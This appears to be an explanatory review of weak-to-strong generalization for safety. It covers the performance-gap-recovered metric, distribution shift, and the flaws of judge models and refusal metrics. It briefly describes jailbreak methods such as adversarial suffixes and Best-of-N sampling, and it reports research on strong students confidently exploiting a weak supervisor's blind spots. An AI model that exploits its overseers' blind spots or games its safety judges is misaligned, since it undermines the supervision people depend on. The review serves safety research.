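# Measuring whether safety learned from weak supervision survives distribution shift and adaptive attack

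## How recovered performance is measured when a weak model supervises a strong one

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model, trained on labels from a less capable one, to outperform that model at the task. AI safety researchers study it as a scaled-down version of a problem they expect when people supply the labels. Developers steer current language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, or a safe one from a dangerous one.

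Human raters cannot reliably judge some of what advanced systems produce. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A rater could hardly tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run, so the rater's safety labels will often be wrong. It is hard to test directly what a strong system learns from such labels, because an experimenter needs correct answers to score the system against, and those are scarce where human judgement fails. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, therefore studied an analogous setup in which a small model replaces the human rater, a large model replaces the advanced system, and the task has known correct labels.

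This might not work, because the large model could learn to reproduce the small one's labels, mistakes included, which is what it is trained to do. But pretraining on a great deal of text may already have given the large model a good internal grasp of, for example, whether an answer is harmful. In that case, the labels only have to point it to the right concept rather than teach the concept from scratch.

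### Three models and one ratio

To create the weak supervisor, the researchers first split the training data in half, keeping related items (such as two questions about the same passage) on the same side. They train a small pretrained model on the correct labels of one half, then have it predict labels for the other half. They use separate halves because a model labelling its own training examples would mostly recall the right answers, and they want labels with the errors a weaker judge really makes. On classification tasks the labels are probabilities, so the model may label an item "0.8 correct" where a human would just label it "correct".

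The researchers then train a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half of the data using only the supervisor's labels. Finally, they train the same large model on correct labels. The performance of this ceiling model estimates what the large model can do when its supervision has no errors. They score the supervisor, student and ceiling model on the same held-out test set, against correct labels.

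The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling model − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 1, or 100%, means the student did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means it only matched its supervisor. PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor and above 100% if it does better than the ceiling model. It becomes unstable when the supervisor and the ceiling model score nearly the same.

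Burns and colleagues ran one of their experiments on image classification. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a small classifier on top of DINO ViT-B/8, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student, trained on AlexNet's labels, reached 64.2%, and the ceiling model reached 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, so the PGR is 41.5%.

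The same experiment also shows how the ratio can mislead. With an older network architecture as the strong model, the student reached only 60.7%, but the ceiling was also lower, at 63.7%. The PGR was about 58%, which is higher than the more accurate student's. Because PGR measures each student against its own ceiling, it should not be used to rank students with different ceilings.

### Results from 2023, and why errors matter

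The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language-classification datasets, students almost always outperformed their supervisors. PGR stayed above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often passed 50% for the largest students. Adding a confidence loss, which rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions when they conflict with the supervisor's labels, raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero for the smallest supervisors but above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

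Results were weakest on reward modeling, the task closest to safety training. In RLHF, reward models learn to score answers as human raters would. On the data used for ChatGPT's reward models, students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Newer experiments have recovered more. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter one and, with plain training, found PGRs between 32% and 146% on six public datasets. But the accuracy gains were small, since the whole gap between supervisor and ceiling was only about two to five points.

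Burns and colleagues also found that label accuracy only partly determines whether a student improves on its supervisor. When they corrupted correct labels at random, students could still largely learn the right answers, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. When they wrote the supervisor's verdict into each prompt, making it trivially easy to copy, average PGR under plain training dropped from around 20% to 0.2%. A student therefore inherits errors to the extent that they are regular enough to imitate. A supervisor that misjudges one whole type of harm, or one style of writing, makes regular errors of this kind.

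### Three data sets and two kinds of shift

The three models involve three sets of data: the examples used to train the supervisor, the examples it then labelled for the student, and the examples used to test all three models. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the original design assumes all three sets come from a single distribution. Burns and colleagues took one dataset, split its training portion between the supervisor and the student, and tested on the rest. This gives a matched test set, whose questions have the same type, source and labelling rules as those the student saw in training.

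Real supervision will rarely be this simple, and it can fail in two places. In the table, A and B are two different distributions.

| Design | Supervisor's training data | Data the supervisor labels | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (matched) | A | A | A |
| Supervisor shift | A | B | B |
| Deployment shift | A | A | B |

Under supervisor shift, the supervisor labels data unlike the data it learned from. Jeon and colleagues compare it to a radiologist who knows the images from one scanner and has to read those from another. They define the size of the shift as the rise in a model's expected error when it moves from the supervisor's training data to the data the supervisor labels. The student trains and is tested on the same kind of data, but its labels are worse. Under deployment shift, the labels are as good as in the original design, but the student is tested or used on unfamiliar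 data. Le and colleagues study a strict version, in which no example from the new dataset is used to train the supervisor, produce the labels or tune the student.

The distinction between supervisor shift and deployment shift affects how to interpret a PGR. Under supervisor shift, the ceiling model is trained on correct labels for B and tested on B, so its score is still a fair measure of full recovery. Under deployment shift, the ceiling model is also tested outside its training distribution, so it may score poorly on B for reasons unrelated to weak labels.

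Experiments by Jeon and colleagues, again with AlexNet and DINO ViT-B/8, show that shift can matter a great deal. On matched ImageNet data, the supervisor, student and ceiling model averaged 54.90%, 66.83% and 74.49%, a PGR of about 61%. On three datasets where AlexNet had to label images from new camera locations, hospitals or time periods, the average PGR was 1.8%. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the drop can't be attributed cleanly to shift, but it is big enough that the effect of shift could still be large.

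### How safety is scored

PGR is calculated from a performance metric. For classification that metric is accuracy, but safety has several candidate metrics that measure different things.

Preference accuracy is the usual measure for reward models. A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two answers, one of which a human or another rater preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the probability it assigns to answer *a* beating answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, so guessing yields 50%. In a harmlessness dataset, the preferred answer is normally the less harmful one. The measure is easy to compute and objective given the labels, but a reward model only grades answers and doesn't respond to dangerous requests itself. High preference accuracy is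 therefore evidence about the training signal, but it doesn't establish how a chatbot trained on that signal will behave.

Researchers measure behaviour by sending a model harmful requests and examining its responses. The simplest statistic is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most work on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests that its developer meant it to refuse) equates safety with refusal, and that critics increasingly question this. One problem is that a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. Another is that some of the requests may not be harmful, so answering them does not make a model unsafe. In one published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how to get on well with adult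 dating apps. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbade.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, and the safe-response rate is one minus this share. The PGR is the same with either rate, because switching between them flips the sign of both the numerator and the denominator.

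The definition doesn't specify how many tries the attacker gets, which can greatly affect the success rate. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on any one try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but the first figure allowed 392 sampled answers per request and the second allowed one. In their own rerun with a different set of prompts, they gave Llama 2 7B Chat each plain request 50 times, with the randomness of its output increased and no attack, and got at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. For a PGR based on attack success, the supervisor, student and ceiling model must therefore all face the same number of tries under the same counting rule.

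### The judge model

Somebody or something has to decide whether an answer is harmful. With thousands of answers this is rarely a person. Most studies use a judge model, a language model that reads the request and the answer and returns a verdict, and its mistakes feed straight into the score. Chouldechova and colleagues work out how. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Then, on average,

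measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally unsafe systems and still give them different measured rates of harm. In the example, half of each system's answers are harmful (α = 0.5), and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. For the first system, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 0.46. For the second, it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, which gives 0.60.

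If the judge makes errors at the same rates on all three models, both differences in the PGR formula shrink by the same factor, so the PGR doesn't change. But the PGR can be wrong when the error rates differ. Suppose the system measured at 0.60 were the weak supervisor, the one measured at 0.46 were the student, and a ceiling model were measured at 0.30. The PGR would be 0.14 divided by 0.30, or 47%, even though the student is actually no safer than its supervisor.

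A judge's error rates probably do differ in practice. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by as much as 0.24, and a small supervisor and a large student are likely to write in different styles. Attacks make the problem worse because they can push a model into garbled or evasive output unlike anything the judge's makers tested it on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four established judges with 6,642 human labels, on answers from four open-weight models under five methods of attack, and found average accuracy only slightly above chance. That figure applies to hard cases, because the human labellers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But an attack with many tries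 collects hard cases. Best-of-N, one of the five methods, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so a judge with even a small false positive rate will eventually count a failed attempt as a success.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack. In a weak-to-strong study, people would need to label a sample of answers from the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model.

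### Fixed and adaptive attacks

An attack success rate also depends on where the attacks came from. A fixed attack set is a collection of adversarial inputs prepared in advance and given unchanged to every model, such as prompts that wrap a dangerous request in a role-play or strings of odd characters that once broke another model. Using the same inputs makes the comparison simple and easy to repeat. But an input built to exploit one model's weakness may fail on another for incidental reasons, so a low success rate can reflect the age or origin of the attacks as much as the safety of the model.

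An adaptive attack is optimised against the particular model or defence under test. The attacker tries an input, observes the model's response, adjusts the input and tries again. In one well-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a program adds a meaningless suffix to the request and repeatedly replaces parts of it to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. In another, a second language model rewrites the request after each failure. Because each model faces different attacks, an experimenter has to hold the attacker's method and effort equal across models.

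Both are forms of deployment shift, as the table above uses the term. The adaptive attack is the extreme form, because the attacker chooses test inputs that the model fails to handle. Training a strong student on matched data does not prepare it for such inputs, and a matched test set would not reveal this weakness.

A student can recover the whole performance gap on matched data and none of it after even a mild shift. In one experiment by Le and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student learned from weak labels on Anthropic Harmless, a dataset of human judgements about which of two answers is less harmful. On the matched test set, its preference accuracy was 73.11%, against 70.02% for the supervisor and 72.54% for the ceiling model, which gives a PGR of 122.6%. On RAIL, another harmlessness dataset, student and supervisor both scored 88.49%, although the ceiling model's 90.24% shows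 that improvement was possible. With the confidence loss, the matched PGR rose to 129.4%, but the student scored 0.31 points below its supervisor on RAIL. A loss that small is within the variation between training runs, so it is safer to read it as no gain. A matched PGR doesn't show how often this happens with other datasets, with harms and languages absent from the training labels, or with attackers who adapt.

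## Safety gains on test data that matches the training data

Le and colleagues note that most weak-to-strong experiments test students on data that matches or nearly matches their training data. On such tests, students usually do better than their supervisors at safety tasks, but the gains vary widely and some of the measures are crude.

### The 2024 pilot study

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) ran early experiments with GPT-1 and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019. They used GPT-2 small to supervise GPT-2 medium for safety and legal reasoning. For toxicity, they also used GPT-1.

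Ye and colleagues measured safety as accuracy in classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Their data combined 6,421 unsafe prompts from AdvBench and S-Eval, two collections of harmful requests, with 5,047 safe prompts written by ChatGPT. The supervisor's accuracy was 0.725, the student's 0.750 and the ceiling model's 0.863, so the student recovered about 18% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling (PGR). They then trained several supervisors on random resamples of the data and combined their labels by vote. This raised the supervisor's accuracy to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754, but PGR fell slightly, to 17.4%, because the supervisor improved more than the student.

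In the toxicity task, the models continued sentences from the web, and Perspective API, an automated rater, scored the continuations. The training data contained only text with toxicity scores below 0.5. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model, which gives a PGR of about 63%. Ye and colleagues print 0.373, which is the share of the gap that the student did not recover. This looks much better than the safety result, but some of the student's sample continuations are barely English, such as one that includes "i will be a new york city, i am a black knight". The student's low toxicity may therefore partly reflect text that has little meaning.

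The legal task was to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a user's question. The student also outperformed its supervisor on this task, although it tests careful reading more than safety.

None of the three tasks measures whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. The paper does include one example, a request for help building a website that automatically plays adult videos. The ceiling model declined, while the supervisor and the student produced unrelated remarks about their lives. The pilot is best read as an early sign that weak labels can slightly improve safety classification in models far less capable than current ones.

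### Larger models and other training methods

Experiments with larger models also find gains. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on CAI-Harmless, a dataset of paired answers. They trained each supervisor on 4,000 pairs, had it relabel another 4,000 to train the students, and tested on a further 4,000. The students judged harmlessness more accurately than their supervisors in most pairings.

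*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers that a student wrote, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The student was Llama 2 70B, its three supervisors had 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and a separate reward model rated the answers. With plain training on weak labels, the student scored 58.49 on Anthropic Harmless, part of the larger HH-RLHF dataset, and 51.44 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset from Peking University.

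Lyu and colleagues then tried a method in which the supervisors and the student learn from each other's answers over several rounds. Each model also learns to avoid answers from a copy of itself that the researchers trained to behave badly. After three rounds, the student's scores were 70.25 and 63.49. On HH-RLHF harmlessness prompts, human raters preferred this student's answers in 69% of comparisons with a student trained with the confidence loss, and preferred the other student's answers in 14%. But with only one supervisor, performance began to fall after the second round.

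These are substantial improvements over plain training, but they can't be used to calculate a PGR because Lyu and colleagues compare training methods with each other, not with a ceiling model. The supervisors also improve during training, so the final score measures what the whole procedure can achieve rather than how much a student can learn from a supervisor that stays weak.

Whether a student outperforms its supervisor appears to depend heavily on pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining) from the Pythia and OLMo model families. Students outperformed their supervisors only when they started from checkpoints far enough into pretraining. This fits the idea that weak labels point a student towards concepts it already has. In the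 paper's mathematical model, the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by its supervisor's systematic errors.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is uncertain

If the supervisor's errors limit the student, it matters where the student's remaining errors fall. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) examined where they fall in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, with Llama-3.2-3B as the supervisor and Llama-3.1-8B as the student. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and 15,000 from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and split each set equally between training the supervisor, relabelling for the student and matched testing.

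The study compared four training pipelines, combining two ways of training the supervisor with two ways of training the student. The supervisor learned either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), imitating the answers that humans preferred, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The student learned either by SFT on the answers that the supervisor preferred, or by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, a reward model learns the supervisor's preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the student to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

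For each test pair, Osooli and colleagues computed a confidence score from the probabilities that a model gives to the two answers, averaged over their length. A score near 1 means the model strongly favours the answer that humans preferred, 0.5 means it favours neither, and near 0 means it strongly favours the wrong answer. They call an error *blind-spot deception* if the student is confidently wrong while the supervisor is uncertain, which at their main threshold means a student score below 0.25 and a supervisor score between 0.25 and 0.75. The blind-spot rate is the share of the student's errors, not of all test pairs, that meet this definition.

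The term "deception" follows Yang and colleagues, who gave students a second training goal that conflicted with harmlessness and examined which correct judgements they then lost. Roughly 20% or more of the lost judgements, and over 50% in some cases, were ones where a strong model knew the right answer and the supervisor did not. This share grew with the capability gap. Yang and colleagues suspect that strong models exploit what their supervisors don't know, but acknowledge that when there is no conflicting goal, errors in the weak labels could produce a similar pattern. Osooli and colleagues likewise caution that their measure does not prove strategic intent.

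The blind-spot rate differed greatly between pipelines:

| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Student's training | Blind-spot rate | Student's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.2% | 0.014 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RLAIF | 1.9% | 0.016 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF | SFT | 0.6% | 0.014 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF | RLAIF | 45.7% | 0.088 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 2.3% | 0.025 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | RLAIF | 16.2% | 0.041 |
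| HH-RLHF | RLHF | SFT | 4.0% | 0.025 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF | RLAIF | 7.3% | 0.050 |

The students made between 2,339 and 2,802 errors on 5,000 test pairs, which implies an accuracy of 44% to 53%, about what guessing would achieve. The experiment therefore shows what kinds of errors students make, but doesn't add to the evidence that students gain on matched data.

Two of the figures behind the 45.7% are also inconsistent. Osooli and colleagues give the standard deviation of that student's confidence as 0.117, but they also count 847 blind-spot errors with confidence below 0.2, which alone would push the standard deviation above 0.12. One of the figures may be wrong, or they may come from different training runs.

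### The link with variance

The last column of the table is the quantity most closely associated with the blind-spot rate. Their rank correlation across the eight settings is 0.929, where 1 would mean identical orderings. It is still 0.893 without the extreme PKU-SafeRLHF result. Osooli and colleagues suggest that high variance could serve as an early warning, but they call the finding exploratory and did not test whether reducing variance reduces the errors.

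Some of this correlation is probably built into the measures. To estimate the variance, Osooli and colleagues had the supervisor relabel each prompt three times and measured how much the student's confidence in the supervisor's choice changed. If the student strongly favours one answer, that confidence changes sharply when the supervisor's label flips. High variance should therefore be most common where the student is confident and the supervisor is inconsistent, which is close to what the blind-spot rate measures.

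Variance alone doesn't explain the blind-spot rates, however. On HH-RLHF, the student with the highest variance had an RLHF-trained supervisor, but its blind-spot rate was less than half that of the RLAIF student with an SFT-trained supervisor. A broader measure in the same study, which also counts cases where the supervisor was confidently wrong, helps explain the difference. About 23% of the first student's errors were confident mistakes that its supervisor also made confidently, compared with about 8% for the second student. The higher-variance student was confidently wrong more often, but mostly because it shared its supervisor's wrong preferences.

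### A bound on the student's risk

Osooli and colleagues also derive a limit on how badly a student can do. Here a model's risk is the average squared difference between its estimate of an answer's reward and the true reward. The disagreement between student and supervisor is the average squared difference between their two estimates. Then

student's risk ≤ (√supervisor's risk + √disagreement)²

A student whose estimates stay close to a good supervisor's can't have a very high risk. If the supervisor's risk is 0.04 and the disagreement between the two is 0.01, the square roots are 0.2 and 0.1, so the student's risk is at most (0.2 + 0.1)², or 0.09. The student's variance affects this bound through the disagreement, which grows as the student's estimates vary more and shrinks as they rise and fall together with the supervisor's.

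The bound can't show that a student has improved, because it is never lower than the supervisor's risk. In the example, the student's risk could be as low as 0.01 if it disagreed with its supervisor only to correct mistakes, or as high as 0.09 if its disagreements made the same mistakes worse. The bound also concerns averages over one set of prompts and the supervisor's answers to them, so it doesn't cover other data.

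Nor does it reveal where the errors are. The highest estimated bound on HH-RLHF, 0.249, belonged to the pipeline with an RLHF-trained supervisor and an SFT-trained student, which had a blind-spot rate of only 4.0%. The pipeline with the 16.2% rate had a bound of 0.174. (These estimates are approximate, since Osooli and colleagues used confidence scores in place of true rewards.)

### Equal accuracy with different errors

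An average can hide a lot, as a made-up example shows. Two student models are tested on the same matched set of 1,000 pairs. The supervisor is confident on 800 and uncertain on 200.

| | Pairs | Student A's errors | Student B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor confident | 800 | 80 | 20 |
| Supervisor uncertain | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Both students are 90% accurate, so if the supervisor scores 85% and the ceiling model 95%, both have a PGR of 50%. But if the students are confident in all their errors, A's blind-spot rate is 20% and B's is 80%. A is wrong on one in ten of the pairs the supervisor is uncertain about, and B on four in ten.

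Now suppose both students are tested on new data where the supervisor would be uncertain on half the examples, and their error rates within each group stay the same. A is still 90% accurate, while B falls to about 79% only because the mix of examples has changed. In practice, the error rates might also rise or fall.

An average on matched data also can't show whether a student has learned to detect harm or something that happens to accompany harm in that dataset. In the pilot study by Ye and colleagues, the safe prompts came from ChatGPT and include requests to explain the importance of the World Bank or discuss the cultural significance of music festivals. A model could classify many of these correctly just because they read like essay questions. This shortcut would also raise the student's score on a test set built in the same way.

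A supervisor is likely to be uncertain more often, or confidently wrong, on harms or languages that were missing from its training. If a student's errors already cluster where its supervisor is uncertain, as B's do, then its matched score may be a poor guide to how it handles those harms or languages. This is a reason to test students on other data, but it isn't evidence that they fail there. Osooli and colleagues tested only on pairs from the datasets they trained on, and some of the pairs that left the supervisor uncertain may have been close calls. A student might also handle an unfamiliar harm well because it learned about that harm in pretraining, even if its supervisor did not.

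## Supervisors that label unfamiliar data

People who supervise AI systems will sometimes have to judge material they know little about. Jeon and colleagues tested how much a student still gains when its supervisor labels unfamiliar data. They scored all three models on held-out examples of that data, so only the supervisor worked outside its training distribution.

In this design, a low PGR means that poor labels limited the student's performance. A high PGR would show that the student performed well despite being trained on labels from a supervisor unfamiliar with the data. It would not show that the student can handle data unfamiliar to the student itself, which would require a test under deployment shift.

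### Damaged photographs

The clearest comparison uses ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, noise and fog. AlexNet, trained on undamaged photographs, labeled damaged ones to supervise DINO ResNet50, a stronger image model. The subjects of the photographs stay the same, which avoids a weakness of comparing ImageNet with datasets from other fields, but the damage makes the task harder for every model.

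| Damage | Supervisor's accuracy | Ceiling model's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| Colour saturation | 45.7% | 59.7% | 44.4% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Fog | 13.9% | 47.3% | 1.9% |
| Impulse noise | 4.2% | 37.1% | −1.8% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −9.0% |

These results come from a ready-made AlexNet. Jeon and colleagues also ran the experiment with supervisors whose final layer they had retrained from different random starting points. Students did worse than their supervisors on 6 of the 19 kinds of damage with the ready-made supervisor, on 14 with the retrained ones, and on 11 when results were averaged over the two set-ups. One of the 14 looks like a mistake, because the paper gives a negative PGR for fog although the student's accuracy (14.04%) was slightly above the supervisor's (13.92%). Correcting it would reduce the 11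 to 10.

The students that did worse than their supervisors did so by less than two percentage points. The bigger failure is that the students gained so little when much larger gains were possible. Under impulse noise, the ceiling model's accuracy was almost nine times the supervisor's, so the strong model could learn to recognise many of these photographs. But about 96% of the supervisor's labels were wrong, probably in regular ways, since the same kind of noise affected every image.

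Results were similar on the three real-world image datasets, where plain training recovered an average of 1.8% of the gap: 4.2% for photographs from new camera locations, 2.5% for scans from new hospitals and −1.3% for images from new time periods.

### Reviews by unfamiliar customers

Language models lost less under a milder shift. Amazon-WILDS, from the benchmark *WILDS* (2020), is a dataset of product reviews in which a model has to judge the reviewer's sentiment. The benchmark keeps some reviewers out of the training data, and in the shifted condition the supervisor labelled reviews by people whose writing it had never seen.

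| Supervisor and student | Shift | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B and 8B | No | 69.74% | 70.23% | 71.33% | 31.0% |
| Llama, 1B and 8B | Yes | 68.17% | 68.60% | 72.15% | 10.9% |
| Qwen, 0.5B and 7B | No | 67.71% | 68.61% | 69.42% | 52.6% |
| Qwen, 0.5B and 7B | Yes | 66.34% | 67.69% | 70.78% | 30.4% |

PGR fell by about 20 points for both pairs, even though the shift barely reduced one student's gain over its supervisor and increased the other's. The Llama student gained 0.43 points with the shift and 0.49 without it, while the Qwen student gained 1.35 with it and 0.90 without it. PGR fell because the gap to be recovered more than doubled. The supervisors were a little worse on unfamiliar reviewers, and the ceiling models were better, perhaps because the shifted condition had more training examples.

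So a drop in PGR under supervisor shift can mean that students learn less from their supervisors, as with the damaged photographs, or only that there is more left to learn. Readers need all three scores to tell which. They also need the scores to see when a PGR reflects a very small gain. When a supervisor trained on Indian medical exam questions labelled American ones, for example, a PGR of 17.9% came from a gain of 0.3 points.

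### A helpfulness supervisor that labels for harmlessness

Only one of the shifts concerns safety. It uses HH-RLHF, which has separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected them. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two answers. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer.

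Jeon and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor (Qwen2.5-0.5B) on helpfulness pairs, then had it choose the better answer in harmlessness pairs. They used these choices to train a 7-billion-parameter student from the same family with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. For comparison, they trained another supervisor on harmlessness data from the start.

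GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, served as the judge. It read a query with two answers, one from the model under test, and picked the more harmless answer. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

| Supervisor's training data | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (shift) | 59.82% | 61.38% | 66.98% | 21.8% |
| Harmlessness (no shift) | 59.82% | 61.49% | 66.98% | 23.3% |

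Taken at face value, the results suggest that the shift made almost no difference, and that a supervisor trained only on helpfulness could teach harmlessness nearly as well as one trained on harmlessness. That would be encouraging, but it is surprising given other researchers' findings on reward models trained on the same data.

Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness pairs judged harmlessness pairs significantly worse than chance. This makes sense, because the most helpful answer to a request for help with a bank robbery is usually the most harmful one. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) saw the same effect in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, a range that includes the size of the supervisor here. They tested the models on four sets of paired answers in which the right choice is a refusal. Models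 trained on helpfulness chose correctly in 0.2% to 18.7% of cases, depending on the set, compared with 88.7% to 99.0% for models trained on harmlessness.

A supervisor like this would label many harmlessness pairs backwards, and a student trained on its labels should become more harmful. Jeon and colleagues don't report how many of their supervisor's labels were correct, so it's unclear whether the student overcame bad labels or the labels were better than the other studies suggest. The supervisor's win rate can't settle this, because it measures how good the supervisor's own answers are, not how well the supervisor chooses between answers written by others.

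The baselines are also a problem. The two supervisors trained on different data, yet their win rates are identical to two decimal places. The two ceiling models also have identical win rates, although the shifted condition had three times as much training data. Jeon and colleagues may have measured each baseline once and used it for both conditions. If so, at least one PGR was calculated from the wrong baselines. For example, if the helpfulness-trained supervisor's true win rate was 55%, the PGR under shift would be 53%, with no change in the student.

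The extra training data also makes the students hard to compare. Jeon and colleagues say it raised performance in the shifted condition. With equal amounts of data, the student with the helpfulness-trained supervisor might have done worse, so the experiment can't show that the shift was harmless.

The judge also cannot reliably detect a difference this small. The students' win rates differ by 0.11 points, or about one verdict in 1,000. The test set had 1,000 samples, so if each received one verdict, the standard error of each win rate would be about 1.5 points, roughly as large as the student's gain over its supervisor.

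GPT-4o isn't fully consistent either. In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), it judged the same pairs of answers for safety twice and changed 3.1% of its verdicts, which moved win rates by 0.6 points. Adding only an apology to the start of one model's answers moved that model's win rate by 13 points. A student could therefore appear safer just because it had learned to apologise. The order of the answers also affected GPT-4o's verdicts, but Jeon and colleagues randomised the order.

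A different judge might have given different results. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judge models, including the smaller GPT-4o mini. The judges agreed fairly closely on the safety of responses to overtly harmful requests, such as those about violence, but disagreed strongly about advice in regulated fields such as finance.

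This experiment used one pair of models and one judge, so it provides little evidence either way on whether safety training survives supervisor shift. A convincing version would report the accuracy of the supervisor's labels, measure every baseline separately and give both students the same amount of data.

### Combining several supervisors

Jeon and colleagues also propose RAVEN (Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg), a method for coping with supervisor shift. It relies on differences between supervisors, which can be equally good on familiar data but vary widely on unfamiliar data. Across AlexNet supervisors that differed only in their random starting points, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 points on ImageNet but 6.6 points on photographs from new camera locations. A student could rely on the supervisor that adapted best if there were a way to identify it.

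The method has four steps:

1. Train several supervisors, usually three, on the same data from different random starting points. Each one then labels all of the student's training examples.
2. Warm up the student on only those examples where all the supervisors predict the same answer, giving each supervisor equal weight. This takes 10% to 50% of the training run.
3. Continue with all the examples. The training label is now a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions, and the weights, which always sum to 1, are learned along with the student.
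4. After each batch of examples, adjust both the student and the weights to reduce the difference between the student's predictions and the weighted labels. The supervisors themselves don't change.

Suppose three supervisors put the probability that an answer is harmful at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. With equal weights, the label is 0.57. If the student has learned weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the label is 0.74.

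No correct labels are involved in learning the weights. If *Cᵢ* is the average disagreement between the student and supervisor *i*, and *θᵢ* is that supervisor's weight, the weights are chosen to reduce

θ₁C₁ + θ₂C₂ + … + θₘCₘ

This shifts weight towards whichever supervisor agrees most with the student. Without the warm-up, an untrained student would favour supervisors that happened to match its initial guesses. After the warm-up, the student should resemble the supervisors' consensus. Jeon and colleagues argue that the best supervisor is usually closest to that consensus, and in most of their image experiments the best supervisor ended up with the highest weight.

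The standard DPO formula for preference training has no place for the weights, so the researchers scaled its two terms, one for each answer, according to how strongly the weighted supervisors prefer one answer to the other.

The table gives the PGR for plain training with one supervisor, for a simple average of three supervisors, and for RAVEN with three.

| Task | Plain training | Simple average | RAVEN |
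|---|---|---|---|
| Three image datasets, shift | 1.8% | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| Amazon reviews, Llama 8B, shift | 10.9% | 7.0% | 74.6% |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen 7B, shift | 30.4% | 29.2% | 85.9% |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen 14B, shift | 49.7% | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Harmlessness, shift | 21.8% | 40.6% | 58.9% |
| Harmlessness, no shift | 23.3% | 22.5% | 52.8% |

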